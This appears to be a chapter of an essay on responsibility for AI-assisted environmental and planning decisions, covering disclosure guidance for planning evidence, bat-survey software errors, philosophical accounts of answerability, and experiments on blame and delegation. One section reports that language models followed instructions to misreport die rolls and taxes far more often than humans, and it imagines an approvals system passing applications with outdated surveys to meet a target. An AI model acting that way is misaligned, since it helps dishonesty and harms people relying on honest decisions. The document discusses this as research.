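The Environmental Protection Agency's 2025 inventory of its AI uses includes enforcement. The National Law Review describes a model trained on past compliance data that helps identify likely violators. Another planned tool would examine documents, photographs and videos for violations of lead paint rules. The agency also plans to have AI draft enforcement actions, but it considers the final determination "inherently a government function".

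### Decisions that a person should bear

The agency's phrase suggests a reason for keeping people involved other than catching mistakes. If software became as accurate as the best assessors, the case for human review as a safeguard would weaken, but some philosophers and lawyers would still want a person to decide.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to judgement, so that judge and judged could in principle change places. A judge who sentences a defendant can imagine being the defendant. This gives her decision a weight that a machine's decision would lack, even if the sentence were the same. Vallor and Vierkant have a similar worry about machines that aren't exposed to anyone's reactions, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson tie theirs to the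 equality of citizens.

The argument fits environmental approvals only in part, because some of those affected are animals, and an official can't change places with a cockatoo. But she could be in the position of a farmer whose bore runs dry because of a mine, or of someone whose community loses a sacred site. These people may reasonably want to face an official who understands what she is asking them to give up. Refusing a mine also affects people, including those who hoped to work there.

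An official can take responsibility for an environmental decision without searching for threatened species herself. She can accept software's finding that cockatoos nest in a valley, then decide whether the country should give up the valley and explain her decision to the people who live there. If software reliably found threatened species that people overlooked, rejecting its findings for the symbolic value of human responsibility would lead to animal deaths. Flint is an example of the harm that rejecting good advice can do.

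Accuracy matters least where the law asks for a choice between values. From December, the reformed Act will let the minister approve a project in the national interest even if its impact would otherwise be unacceptable. No record of past decisions could show that such an approval was correct. If the minister justified it by saying that the software had recommended it, the farmer and the Elders would have no way to challenge that reason, and they would be right to ask for her own.

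## AI-assisted evidence in planning decisions in England and Wales

Officials would use AI themselves under the Australian proposal, but in England and Wales AI more often reaches them in evidence that other people have prepared. For example, a planning inspector deciding whether a developer can build houses beside a wood reads a bat survey by the developer's ecologist instead of surveying the wood herself. The ecologist may have used software to identify the bats from recordings of their calls. If the survey missed a species, the inspector's decision may be wrong even if she reasons carefully.

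The Planning Inspectorate, which employs these inspectors, asks people who use AI to say so and to take responsibility for the accuracy of what they send. Some philosophers think people can narrow a responsibility gap in roughly this way, by choosing to answer for something they would not otherwise have to.

### How an inspector relies on other people's evidence

The Inspectorate decides appeals against English councils' planning decisions and examines national infrastructure projects such as large power stations. In an appeal, the developer and the council send statements and expert reports, and residents can comment. Inspectors decide many appeals from the papers and a site visit. At an inquiry, each side can cross-examine the other's experts.

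A planning inspector can learn little about bats from a daytime site visit, so they have to judge the bat survey by other signs, such as the ecologist's qualifications, the dates and method, and whether another expert disagrees. Good writing used to be a weak sign of care as well, because a clear and detailed report took time to produce. A language model can now write one in minutes, even if the fieldwork was inadequate.

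### Three versions of the guidance

According to the Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, inspectors need this information to understand where the material they assess came from and how it was handled. The Inspectorate published the guidance in September 2024 and revised it in February and September 2026. Haycock (2026) compares the three versions in *AI In Planning Casework*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon.

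| What a party using AI has to provide | September 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the AI tool | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sources the AI relied on, and date of use | Yes | No | No |
| Labels in the body of the document | Yes | No | No |
| What the AI was used for | Yes | Yes | Yes, by paragraph, section or image |
| What checks the party made | No | Yes | Yes |
| A separate declaration from each expert | No | No | Yes |

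The first version of the Planning Inspectorate's guidance on AI focused on the AI system and its output. In February 2026 the Inspectorate replaced most of this with a short statement and a "golden rule" that people must use AI responsibly. Since then, parties have had to describe their checks and accept responsibility for accuracy.

The newer declaration is easier to write and gives the inspector a person to question. But if researchers discovered that one version of a bat-identification program confused two species, the Inspectorate could no longer use the declarations to find the cases in which ecologists had relied on it.

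The current guidance applies when someone has "intentionally used" AI to draft or substantially rewrite text, produce a summary or analysis, or generate or alter images. It exempts spellcheckers and other routine tools. It doesn't mention software that identifies bats from recordings. Using this software seems to count as analysis, but an ecologist who has run it for years may think of it as a routine tool.

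A large case may include a surveyor's viability study, an archaeologist's field survey and a bat report. Each expert who used AI must make their own declaration, because the Inspectorate thinks a "catch all" one is unlikely to contain enough information. The rule also makes sense because the planning agent who assembles the file can't know whether the ecologist checked any recordings, so the agent's assurance about them would be worth little. Separate declarations come from the people who could have made the checks, which reduces the problem of many hands. Some of the problem remains, since nobody has to declare that the reports are consistent with one another.

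A council that uses AI to summarise residents' letters must also send the inspector the originals. The Inspectorate says that summaries alone may break the regulations and may leave out something that ought to affect the decision. The same applies to developers who summarise formal consultation responses. Providing the originals is a better safeguard than a declaration because the inspector can check the summary against them.

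### What happens to people who don't comply

The guidance isn't legally binding. Its main sanction is that an inspector may treat improper use of AI as unreasonable behaviour and order the party responsible to pay costs. Haycock reports that inspectors examining national infrastructure projects have a stronger power and can reject a representation that doesn't say where and how its author used AI.

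Awards of costs are a weak protection for bats because they compensate an opponent for wasted money, such as the fee for an expert to disprove a false claim. If nobody notices that a survey missed a roost, nobody spends money on the mistake, so nobody can claim costs.

Compliance also seems poor, at least among objectors. Haycock describes a growing number of AI-written objections that are extremely long, contain factual errors and carry no declaration. As a developers' lawyer he is unlikely to be neutral about objectors, but he also says that AI lets people take part who otherwise wouldn't. He says others are responding by using AI to summarise the objections. A resident's valid point about a bat roost could then pass through two language models before a person reads it, which is another reason to insist on the originals.

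### The Welsh approach

Planning and Environment Decisions Wales (PEDW), which handles planning appeals in Wales, published *How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions* in June 2026. The guidance requires people to declare altered images but does not require a general declaration of AI use. People should be able to defend what they submit, possibly under cross-examination, and should never submit anything they don't understand or know to be accurate.

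The Welsh guidance also deals more directly with sources. A party who used AI must link to the original document and may not cite the AI tool as the source. If the origin of a piece of evidence is unclear, the inspector may reject it. PEDW will disregard images that someone has altered without saying so. Anyone who "knowingly or negligently" presents inaccurate evidence has behaved unreasonably and may have to pay costs.

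The word "negligently" makes the knowledge condition relevant because it covers people who should have known that their evidence was wrong. An ecologist in Wales who never checked the software's output couldn't defend herself by saying that she believed it. The English guidance has much the same effect because ecologists are asked what checks they made.

The two bodies differ more over residents' use of AI. One of the Inspectorate's sample declarations is from a resident who used AI to summarise and understand a transport assessment and then to draft comments on it. PEDW tells people not to use AI services to summarise copyrighted material, including documents from its own casework website. The English approach helps people who can't afford a consultant, but the Inspectorate is asking the resident to vouch for comments on a document that she needed AI to understand. She can report what she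 saw on the road outside her house, but she is less able to check whether the AI has misread a traffic model.

### A bat survey, from recorder to inspector

British law protects all bats and their roosts, so councils often want a survey before they allow building near a likely roost. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, describe how the British Bat Survey, which tracks bat populations across the country, uses AI. Volunteers put out automatic sound recorders. A program called BatDetect2 then searches spectrograms, which are images of the sound's pitch over time, and suggests a species for each call with a confidence score. Ecologists review the uncertain calls, particularly those of rare or hard-to-identify species. The calls they verify help train later versions of the program.

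Ammar and colleagues present the survey as a model of responsible use. One of them works for the Bat Conservation Trust, which processes and verifies the survey's data, and they don't report how often the experts overrule the software. Still, the design is sensible, because the program is set to flag too many possible calls rather than miss some, and people then remove the mistakes.

A program that misses the same share of bat calls every year can still show whether the national trend is up or down. Missed calls matter more in a developer's survey, because a planning decision may depend on whether one rare species uses one wood. Ammar and colleagues recommend testing software again in each new setting and deciding in advance which errors are tolerable for the decision being made.

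In an invented example, a recorder beside the wood picks up 10,000 calls over two weeks, four of them from a barbastelle, a rare woodland bat. On a sensitive setting, the program labels three of the four correctly and wrongly labels 50 other calls as barbastelle. The ecologist checks all 53, rejects 50 and reports that barbastelles are present. On a strict setting, the program misses all four and wrongly labels five other calls as barbastelle. She checks and rejects all five, and reports no barbastelles.

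Counting only whether each call is correctly labelled as barbastelle or not, the accuracy of the two settings is:

Sensitive: (10,000 − 51) / 10,000 ≈ 99.5%

Strict: (10,000 − 9) / 10,000 ≈ 99.9%

The strict setting has the higher accuracy figure but produces the wrong report. Ammar and colleagues therefore want developers to report recall, the share of real barbastelle calls that the program finds, and precision, the share of its barbastelle labels that are correct. Recall is 75% on the sensitive setting and zero on the strict one.

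A random check wouldn't help much. If the ecologist on the strict setting also reviewed 200 of the 9,995 calls that the program had given to other species, her chance of finding at least one of the four barbastelles would be:

1 − (1 − 200 / 9,995)⁴ ≈ 8%

She would do better to look for calls in the barbastelle's frequency range, whatever label the program gave them. This requires an ecologist who knows the species and has some reason to expect it in this wood.

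Errors can enter at other stages too, and different people are able to catch them.

| Stage | Possible error | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The recorder is too far from the trees, or the nights are too cold | Another ecologist, from the map and weather records |
| Storage | Someone deletes calls that the program took for noise | Nobody, once the sound is gone |
| Identification | The program gives a rare bat's call to a common species | The survey's ecologist, if she checks more than the doubtful calls |
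| Writing | A language model drops a caveat or a record | The ecologist, or anyone with the survey data |
| Summary | The planning agent writes "no rare bats" for "none recorded" | The inspector, by reading the survey |

On her own, the inspector has a realistic chance of catching only the last of these. To catch the rest, she needs an expert on the other side, and a council or residents' group may not have one. That expert would also need the recordings. The British Bat Survey keeps only some of its audio to save storage, which is reasonable for measuring a national trend. In a planning case, it would make sense to keep all the recordings until the appeal is over.

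### Invented references

Language models sometimes produce references to studies that don't exist. The RICS Land Journal, a magazine of the surveyors' professional body, warns that the risk of such "hallucinations" in planning submissions is extremely high. It adds that software providers carry no legal liability for them, so the professional who submits the document bears the consequences. Counting invented references in planning files would better show how common the problem is.

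Invented studies are easier to catch than a misidentified bat, because anyone can search for a study online, and the Welsh rule about linking to the original makes the search quicker. It takes longer to discover that a real study doesn't support the claim, because somebody has to read it. The Inspectorate's sample declaration for a planning agent includes a statement that all quotations are genuine extracts from the originals, but no similar statement about references.

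An invented reference in a bat report would also cast doubt on the rest of the report. An ecologist who declared that she had checked everything, but didn't notice that a study was invented, may not have checked the recordings either. The inspector would have good reason to ask for the data, though she couldn't conclude from the invented reference alone that the survey was wrong.

### Can people make themselves responsible?

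The Inspectorate wants a person to declare that they take responsibility. If AI creates responsibility gaps, a declaration might not close them.

David Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011) develops an idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In Williams's example, a careful lorry driver hits a child who has run into the road. The driver isn't at fault, but it would be strange if he felt only what a bystander feels. Enoch distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. He argues that people may be able to make themselves responsible, by an act of will, for things such as their child's behaviour or the unforeseen effects of their own actions. They can do this only for what lies in the "penumbra", or outer edge, of their agency, which excludes things like the movements of the planets.

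The failure to detect the barbastelles seems to fall within the ecologist's penumbra, since she placed the recorder and chose the setting. The planning agent who attached her report to the appeal is less closely connected to the mistake.

In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) applies the idea to AI. He first rejects a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Kiener argues that blame requires fault. If the commander did nothing wrong, a declaration can't make blame fitting, any more than people become hateful by declaring that they are. If she did, she is already to blame and the declaration adds nothing.

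Kiener thinks people can take on "answerability", an obligation to explain to those harmed what happened. This may lead to further duties, such as apologising and preventing a repetition. He compares taking on answerability to making a promise. According to David Owens, whose theory he adapts, promises bind partly because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Someone who receives a promise can insist on it or release the person who made it. Kiener thinks that people harmed by AI have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, which they can then demand or waive. Only someone involved in developing or using the system can satisfy that interest, because a stranger's offer to answer for the harm would be meaningless or even insulting.

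Kiener defends taking responsibility against the possible objection that it is redundant because the victims' need for an explanation already obliges somebody to give one. Kiener replies that wanting to be owed something doesn't make anyone owe it. A neighbour may want you to be obliged to paint his house, but you aren't. Even where an obligation exists, declaring responsibility can make it more specific and help the victim know whom to approach.

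On this account, the ecologist's declaration matters most if she was careful. If she used the sensitive setting, checked every doubtful call and still missed the barbastelles, she isn't to blame, but her declaration commits her to explaining the mistake. If she signed without checking anything, she is to blame in the ordinary way, and the declaration is mainly evidence against her.

The bats can't demand or waive an explanation, so the theory needs someone else with the right to do so. Residents who valued the wood are plausible candidates, but the ecologist addresses her declaration to the inspector, and the guidance gives residents no way to invoke it once the appeal is over.

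The declaration also probably doesn't create any new responsibility. The Inspectorate expects all parties to take responsibility for what they submit, whether or not they used AI. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* states that responsibility "remains with" the applicant, agent or professional. The declaration therefore looks more like an acknowledgement of existing responsibility than a decision to take it on. It is still worth having because it attaches a name and a list of checks to particular paragraphs.

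### Responsibility that comes with the work

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) explains more directly why the ecologist should answer, whether or not they signed. If a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, the parents aren't to blame, but they should apologise and help to clean up. Goetze calls the parents' connection to what the child did "moral entanglement". It arises where it is unclear how far one person's agency extends into the behaviour of somebody or something else.

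An AI system's developers are entangled with it in this way. They chose its training data, adjusted its settings and decided when it was good enough to use, so their intentions shape how it behaves even when they couldn't have predicted a particular mistake. People who decide how to use the system are entangled with it too. Goetze argues that they should therefore take on some of the duties of a person at fault, such as explaining and making amends, without being blameworthy.

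Goetze is not persuaded that professional codes alone can solve the problem. A code can ensure that somebody is held to account, but it doesn't explain why it should be that person, who may reasonably find it unfair. Only requiring someone to sign a declaration has the same weakness. Entanglement explains why the ecologist should be held to account, because their decisions about where to record and what to check are part of the result.

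The account also covers people whom the Inspectorate doesn't ask to sign, including the makers of the software. But Goetze holds that the duty is stronger the more central the connection is to a person's identity. An ecologist devoted to her profession would then, awkwardly, owe more for a missed bat than a colleague who did the same survey but works only for the money. It seems better to tie the duty to what each of them decided and what people were relying on them to do.

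### Signing without control

Signing a report gives the signer an obligation but no extra control or knowledge. A junior ecologist may have to use software her employer bought, with settings she can't change, and finish the report by Friday. Her signature could make her a moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for a system others designed. She may also not be signing voluntarily, if she would lose her job for refusing.

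Kiener answers that explaining is a lighter burden than accepting blame, so it is fair to make it a condition of certain jobs. He calls this "strict answerability" and accepts that it may narrow the responsibility gap without closing it. His reply addresses a lack of control better than a lack of knowledge. She can be asked to explain an error that she couldn't have prevented, but if she knows only that the program found no barbastelles, her explanation won't satisfy anybody.

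Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand argue in *Responsibility beyond Control* (2024) that people can take forward-looking responsibility for things that are still beyond their control, though they also ask whether someone can take on too much. Their argument fits an ecologist with some influence over her work. Before she signs, she can insist on keeping the recordings, ask the software company for its recall figures or pay a colleague to check the calls. Accepting responsibility early gives her a reason to get the control she lacks. A junior ecologist with a tight deadline has little chance to do any of this.

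In 2022 Kiener assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI creates responsibility gaps. By 2025 he was defending the opposite view, arguing in *AI and Responsibility* that the real challenge is "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible instead of none. The bat survey fits this description. The software's developers, the ecologist, her employer and the planning agent all had some part in the error, and each can blame the others. A declaration is useful even if it creates no responsibility, because the inspector can see from it whom to ask first, but it would be a mistake to treat that person as the only one responsible.

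The guidance could reflect this with small changes. An ecological consultancy could sign the declaration alongside its employee, confirming that she had the time, the recordings and the authority to overrule the software. The declaration could also give the program's version and setting, and the number of calls a person had checked. If a person had checked only five of 10,000 calls, the inspector would know that a finding of "no barbastelles" was weak evidence.

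## Experiments on blame and delegation

Suppose that an ecologist's software misses a rare bat and a developer cuts down the wood. Residents may blame the software, while the ecologist feels that the mistake was hardly hers. Who is responsible depends on what people controlled and knew, and on philosophical arguments about whether anyone deserves blame, rather than on these reactions. Researchers have tested whom people blame and how responsible users feel, and some of the stories they gave participants were about environmental harm.

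### A chairman who doesn't care about the environment

*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) reports the best-known of these experiments, which doesn't involve AI. Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He only wants as much profit as possible, so the company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other story is the same except that "help" replaces "harm".

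Of the people who read about a chairman whose decision harmed the environment, 82% said that he had harmed it intentionally. Of those who read about a chairman whose decision helped the environment, 77% said that he had not helped it intentionally. Yet in both stories he knew about the effect, didn't care about it and acted for the money.

The result might have reflected how people think about companies and pollution, so Knobe ran another experiment with 42 people and a military story. In the story, a lieutenant sent a squad to the top of a hill without caring what happened to the soldiers. When this moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% of participants said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70% said he had not intentionally taken them out of it. Over both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for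 praise.

The effect has replicated well. *The Knobe Effect*, a review, lists replications with other stories, cultures and age groups. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments with large samples around the world, found a stronger effect than Knobe had.

Knobe suggests that people may decide whether the chairman acted intentionally partly by how much they blame or praise him. People are readier to blame someone for a bad side effect than to praise them for a good one, and this may be why they are readier to call the bad one intentional. In Knobe's data, people who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the effect intentional, but this correlation doesn't show which judgement came first.

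Fred Adams and Annie Steadman thought that people call the harm intentional mainly to show that they blame the chairman, since "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. Knobe notes in a reply that they accept his findings about how people talk. Richard Holton's 2010 explanation seems more convincing. He argues that someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but that someone follows a norm intentionally only if it guides his decision. People therefore blame the chairman for the harm because he ignored a reason to stop, but give him no credit for the benefit because it played no part in his decision.

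A wind company that shrinks the zone in which its cameras protect eagles, knowing that more eagles will die, is in much the same position as the chairman. Many people would probably say that it killed the eagles intentionally, even if nobody at the company wanted them to die. The managers are responsible whether or not people call the killing intentional. An official who reluctantly accepts some harm after looking for ways to reduce it is less like the chairman, so Knobe's percentages may not apply to her.

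### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, put an AI system in a similar position. In their story, a farming company called Shill & Co. puts "Jarvis" in charge of its potato fields, and Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with AI that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. The outcome also varies. Either a dry season leaves the fertiliser concentrated and many people fall seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes it and nobody does.

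Each of 513 participants in the United States read one of the 12 resulting versions. They rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater and wanted to.

The harm is environmental, but the victims are people, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a robot that harmed only fish or butterflies. Even in the versions that Stuart and Kneer label "no harm", a little pollution reaches the groundwater.

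Blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on what kind of agent Jarvis was. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the kind of agent for about 4%. Participants thought the action about equally wrong whoever did it. They were also about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the employee did, and they still said so when Stuart and Kneer offered them weaker wordings, such as that the robot "had information".

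When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. If the robot knew about the pollution, they also blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although worse outcomes usually bring more blame. Stuart and Kneer call this the "inverse outcome effect". They favour the explanation that once there are victims, people start looking for a human who is really responsible. They warn that if developers used people's blame to train robots, the robots could learn to take greater risks with people's health.

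This finding is too uncertain to rely on heavily yet. The difference between the two outcomes was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047), and not significant when it didn't. The questions about blame also covered only Jarvis, so the experiment can't show whether participants blamed Shill & Co. instead.

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, asked about Shill & Co. as well. In this version of the story, the robot is aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser will pollute the groundwater and uses it anyway. Each of the 347 participants read about one of three robots:

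- A simple robot has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health.
- A more advanced robot has those concepts too, and can form and test hypotheses about what people are thinking.
- The most advanced robot also has something like human emotions.

Participants blamed the simple robot much less than the other two, and the emotions made no clear difference. They also thought Shill & Co. had acted more wrongly when it used the simple robot, and they seemed to blame the company more, but the difference in blame fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift some blame from a company to its machine when the machine is sophisticated enough.

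Participants may instead have been judging how careless the company was, without shifting any blame to the robot. That would be sensible, because a company is more careless if it lets a robot with no concept of pollution choose the fertiliser than if its robot can understand the danger. Researchers could test this explanation by telling participants that all three robots had equally good safety records. If people still blamed the owner of the advanced robot less, a company could escape some blame by advertising that its software "understands" ecosystems, although the claim wouldn't change what its managers knew or controlled.

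### Blame for advice

Unlike Jarvis, which acts alone, most of the software that environmental agencies use only makes recommendations. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) reports that people blamed robots more than humans for moral advice. When the adviser recommended doing nothing, the average blame was 5.3 for a robot and 3.4 for a human. When the adviser recommended acting, the averages were 4.2 and 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance. A tool that advised a manager to leave the scrub alone might therefore attract more blame than a warden who gave the same advice, but the manager would be no less responsible for accepting it.

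Other experiments have found the opposite. Stuart and Kneer describe one by Daniel Shank and colleagues in which an AI system acted alone, acted under supervision or only gave recommendations to a person. Participants typically thought the system was less at fault than the human. The stories differed in many ways, so these results don't establish that the public generally blames AI more or less than people.

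A single question about blame may also miss differences in how people assign responsibility. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha asked about eight meanings of responsibility in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021). They ran two experiments, each with 200 participants, about humans and AI programs that made or advised on bail decisions. Participants blamed the humans and the programs about equally, and held them about equally responsible for causing the outcome. But they assigned more of the present and future duties to the humans. Participants expected both humans and programs to justify their decisions.

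So someone who blames a program may still think that a person has to look after it. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, participants were willing to spread culpability but left more of the active responsibility with people. Participants also wanted a justification, which supports the volunteer who asked why the heath had to be cleared in April. These experiments were about bail, so they are only indirect evidence about environmental decisions.

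In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima and other colleagues found that participants wanted to punish automated agents that did harm, but didn't believe that punishment would deter the machines or achieve retribution. Participants were also unwilling to let machines own assets, so a court would have nothing to take from a machine. People therefore seem to agree with Sparrow that punishing a machine is pointless.

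### Getting a machine to cheat

The way people give instructions to a machine can affect how honestly they behave. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested honesty by having participants watch ten die rolls in private and report the results. For each roll, participants earned the number they reported in US cents. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, and always reporting a six would earn 60.

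Some participants reported die rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them. In one study of 597 people, those in the machine groups had to delegate. In another, of 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The two studies had very similar results.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest | 95% intervals in the two studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% | 90–98% and 93–99% |
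| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% | 67–81% and 67–84% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of training data | About 50% | 43–60% and 37–58% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | 8–19% and 10–25% |

Someone using rules had to write, in effect, "if the die shows a two, report a six". With the dial, a participant could get the same result without mentioning a false report. Köbis and colleagues think this makes it easier to cheat, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. This explanation is plausible, but Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

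The figure for the dial needs some care because participants counted as honest only if they chose the setting at the accuracy end, which was one of seven. Someone who turned the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Some participants who chose a middle setting may have wanted a compromise without thinking of it as lying. But the main results were the same when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of counting honest people, so the method of counting doesn't explain the whole difference.

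In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language to a human or a language model. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a version about taxes, where the money went to the Red Cross, the difference was small. People instructing a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for people instructing a human.

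The larger difference was that the language models obeyed more often than humans did. When told to cheat fully, humans complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The four models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity.

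### An official with a broad goal

Köbis and colleagues didn't test environmental decisions. Their participants played for cents they could keep, and it was always clear what an honest report would be. An official usually gains only indirectly, perhaps by meeting a target, and reasonable people may disagree about what she should do.

The results suggest a danger that some people will set AI systems goals that lead to results they wouldn't be willing to put in writing. For example, an official might tell an approvals system to get 95% of applications through on time, without saying how to treat applications with outdated wildlife surveys. The system might then start passing these applications, even though she never asked for this and might have refused to sign a rule that said "accept surveys of any age".

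Being vague doesn't excuse a person who could have predicted the result or discovered it by testing the system. In the experiments, people were mostly right about what each set of training data would make the machine do, so participants who chose dishonest data could hardly claim they didn't know what it would do.

Replacing a junior employee with software also removes someone who might refuse. An assessor may tell her manager that she won't pass an application without a proper survey, but a language model may pass it unless someone has specifically told it not to. The manager then has more control over the outcome than before, and so more responsibility for it, even if he feels distant from it.

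Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction. Agencies can't avoid broad goals altogether, since a program that learns to set fishing quotas needs a score to maximise. But before the system goes into use, an official could approve its decisions in a dozen difficult cases, including one with an outdated survey, so that she sees in writing how it interprets her goal. The researchers also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which could help an inquiry find out what she asked for.

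### Delegation that makes people behave better

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, a study of people who could give money away, supports the worry about moral cost. Participants who involved an AI in the decision gave significantly less to the recipient. More generous participants were more likely to involve the AI, so a preference for it among selfish people does not explain the lower giving. People who assigned more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. They may have used it because they expected it to take some of the responsibility, or they may have assigned it responsibility afterward as an excuse.

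This kind of behaviour also occurs when people delegate to other people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an older experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to share out money tended to choose the one who would give away the least.

Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found that delegation can also have good effects. Participants played a game designed to study climate change, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common fund. If the group misses its target, everyone may lose the money they have left. Groups succeeded more often when the players delegated their decisions to artificial agents. One likely reason is that the players had to commit in advance and couldn't back out when somebody else paid less.

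A fishing quota formula that countries agree on in advance can work in a similar way, because it stops a minister from raising the quota whenever fishers complain. So whether people delegate seems to matter less than whether they have to say openly what they are delegating.

### How responsible users feel

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and their effects. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* distinguishes an immediate feeling of agency from a judgement about who caused something. Researchers often measure the feeling through intentional binding, an effect on how people perceive time. When people press a button and hear a tone a moment later, the gap seems shorter if they pressed the button voluntarily.

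*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* describes an experiment with a simulated aircraft. As the automation did more of the work, participants gave longer estimates of this gap and rated their own agency lower. Their actual control had also declined, so the weaker feeling was accurate. A wind farm technician who feels little control over cameras that react in ten seconds is probably right too.

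*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators and made the final decision whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk to others. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs. But an indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult situations, so people's reports of their responsibility may differ from what such a measure detects.

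It is hard to know whether to trust the timing measure or people's direct answers. A more recent study, *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, found that the timing measure tracked people's sense of agency when they acted with another person but not when they acted with a computer, which is a reason for caution about using it to study AI. Direct answers can also be unreliable, because someone who has just ordered a strike or approved the clearing of a wood has a motive to play down her part.

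*Rethinking personhood and agency* describes the sense of agency as "not a simple read-out of causal structure". People can feel in control when they aren't, and can feel they lack control when they play a central part. A reserve manager who approves an April clearing may feel that the tool made the decision, even though she could have refused to sign. A junior ecologist may feel terrible about a missed bat, even though her employer chose the software, the settings and the deadline. An inquiry that relied on their feelings would blame the ecologist and excuse the manager.

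How responsible managers feel matters to an agency because a manager who thinks the tool is responsible has less reason to check its advice. If managers do check less in practice, that would add to automation bias. An agency could look for this by asking staff who was responsible for a recent decision and comparing their answers with how often they check or reject the tool's output.

### What the reactions can tell us about responsibility

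Knobe writes that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal", and Stuart and Kneer likewise accept that people may be wrong to blame machines. If most people blamed a Felixer for killing a bilby, the device still couldn't understand the complaint or act on it, and the public's blame wouldn't make the rangers who armed it innocent.

Experiments can test factual claims that philosophers rely on. Sparrow wrote that people typically balk at the idea that machines could be morally responsible. Many participants don't balk at it, so that claim looks too strong. Some philosophers fear that people will take less care to avoid harm if they can delegate the harmful act to a machine. Köbis and colleagues give that fear some support, at least where the incentive to cheat is clear.

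How much public reactions count also depends on one's theory of responsibility. If responsibility rests on feelings such as resentment, as Strawson thought, it seems relevant that people resent some machines. But people can withdraw their resentment when they learn more. A resident who is angry with a bat-identification program may turn her anger on the consultancy when she hears that it ignored a warning about the program. On a theory like Strawson's, informed reactions would presumably count for more than reactions to a story of a few lines.

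Even mistaken reactions can have real effects. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes identifying which elements caused a harm as a critical first step in establishing liability. If a company's description of its robot affects whom people see as the cause, it may also affect whom they decide to sue.

An investigator can guard against some of these effects by separating the decision from its outcome. Suppose two rangers arm identical devices, with the same settings and the same knowledge of the risk, and only one device kills a bilby. The public will probably hear only about that case. If the investigator gave both files to a colleague without saying which device killed the bilby, the colleague would have to judge what each ranger knew and could have changed.

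An official's feelings can be evidence of what she knew. If she wrote to a friend that a survey made her uneasy but approved the project anyway, her unease suggests she had noticed the problem. If she felt calm, an investigator would still have to find out whether she should have been worried.

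## European law on AI and environmental damage

Somebody has to pay for environmental damage even if nobody deserves blame. Under European Union (EU) law, who pays for a damaged river depends little on what anyone knew. A hypothetical accident helps show how the rules fit together.

A water company runs a sewage works beside a trout river. It adds ferric chloride to the waste water to remove phosphorus, and since January 2028 an AI controller, bought from a software developer, has set the dose. One night in March 2028, slime builds up on a sensor and makes it report far more phosphorus than the water contains. The controller raises the dose for six hours, the treated water turns acidic, and nearly all the fish die along six kilometres of river. A fish farm that draws water from the river loses its trout, a family loses the carp in its garden pond, and an angling club has to refund its members.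 One operator is watching four sewage works from a distant control room, and her screen shows the dose but gives no warning.

### Who had duties beforehand

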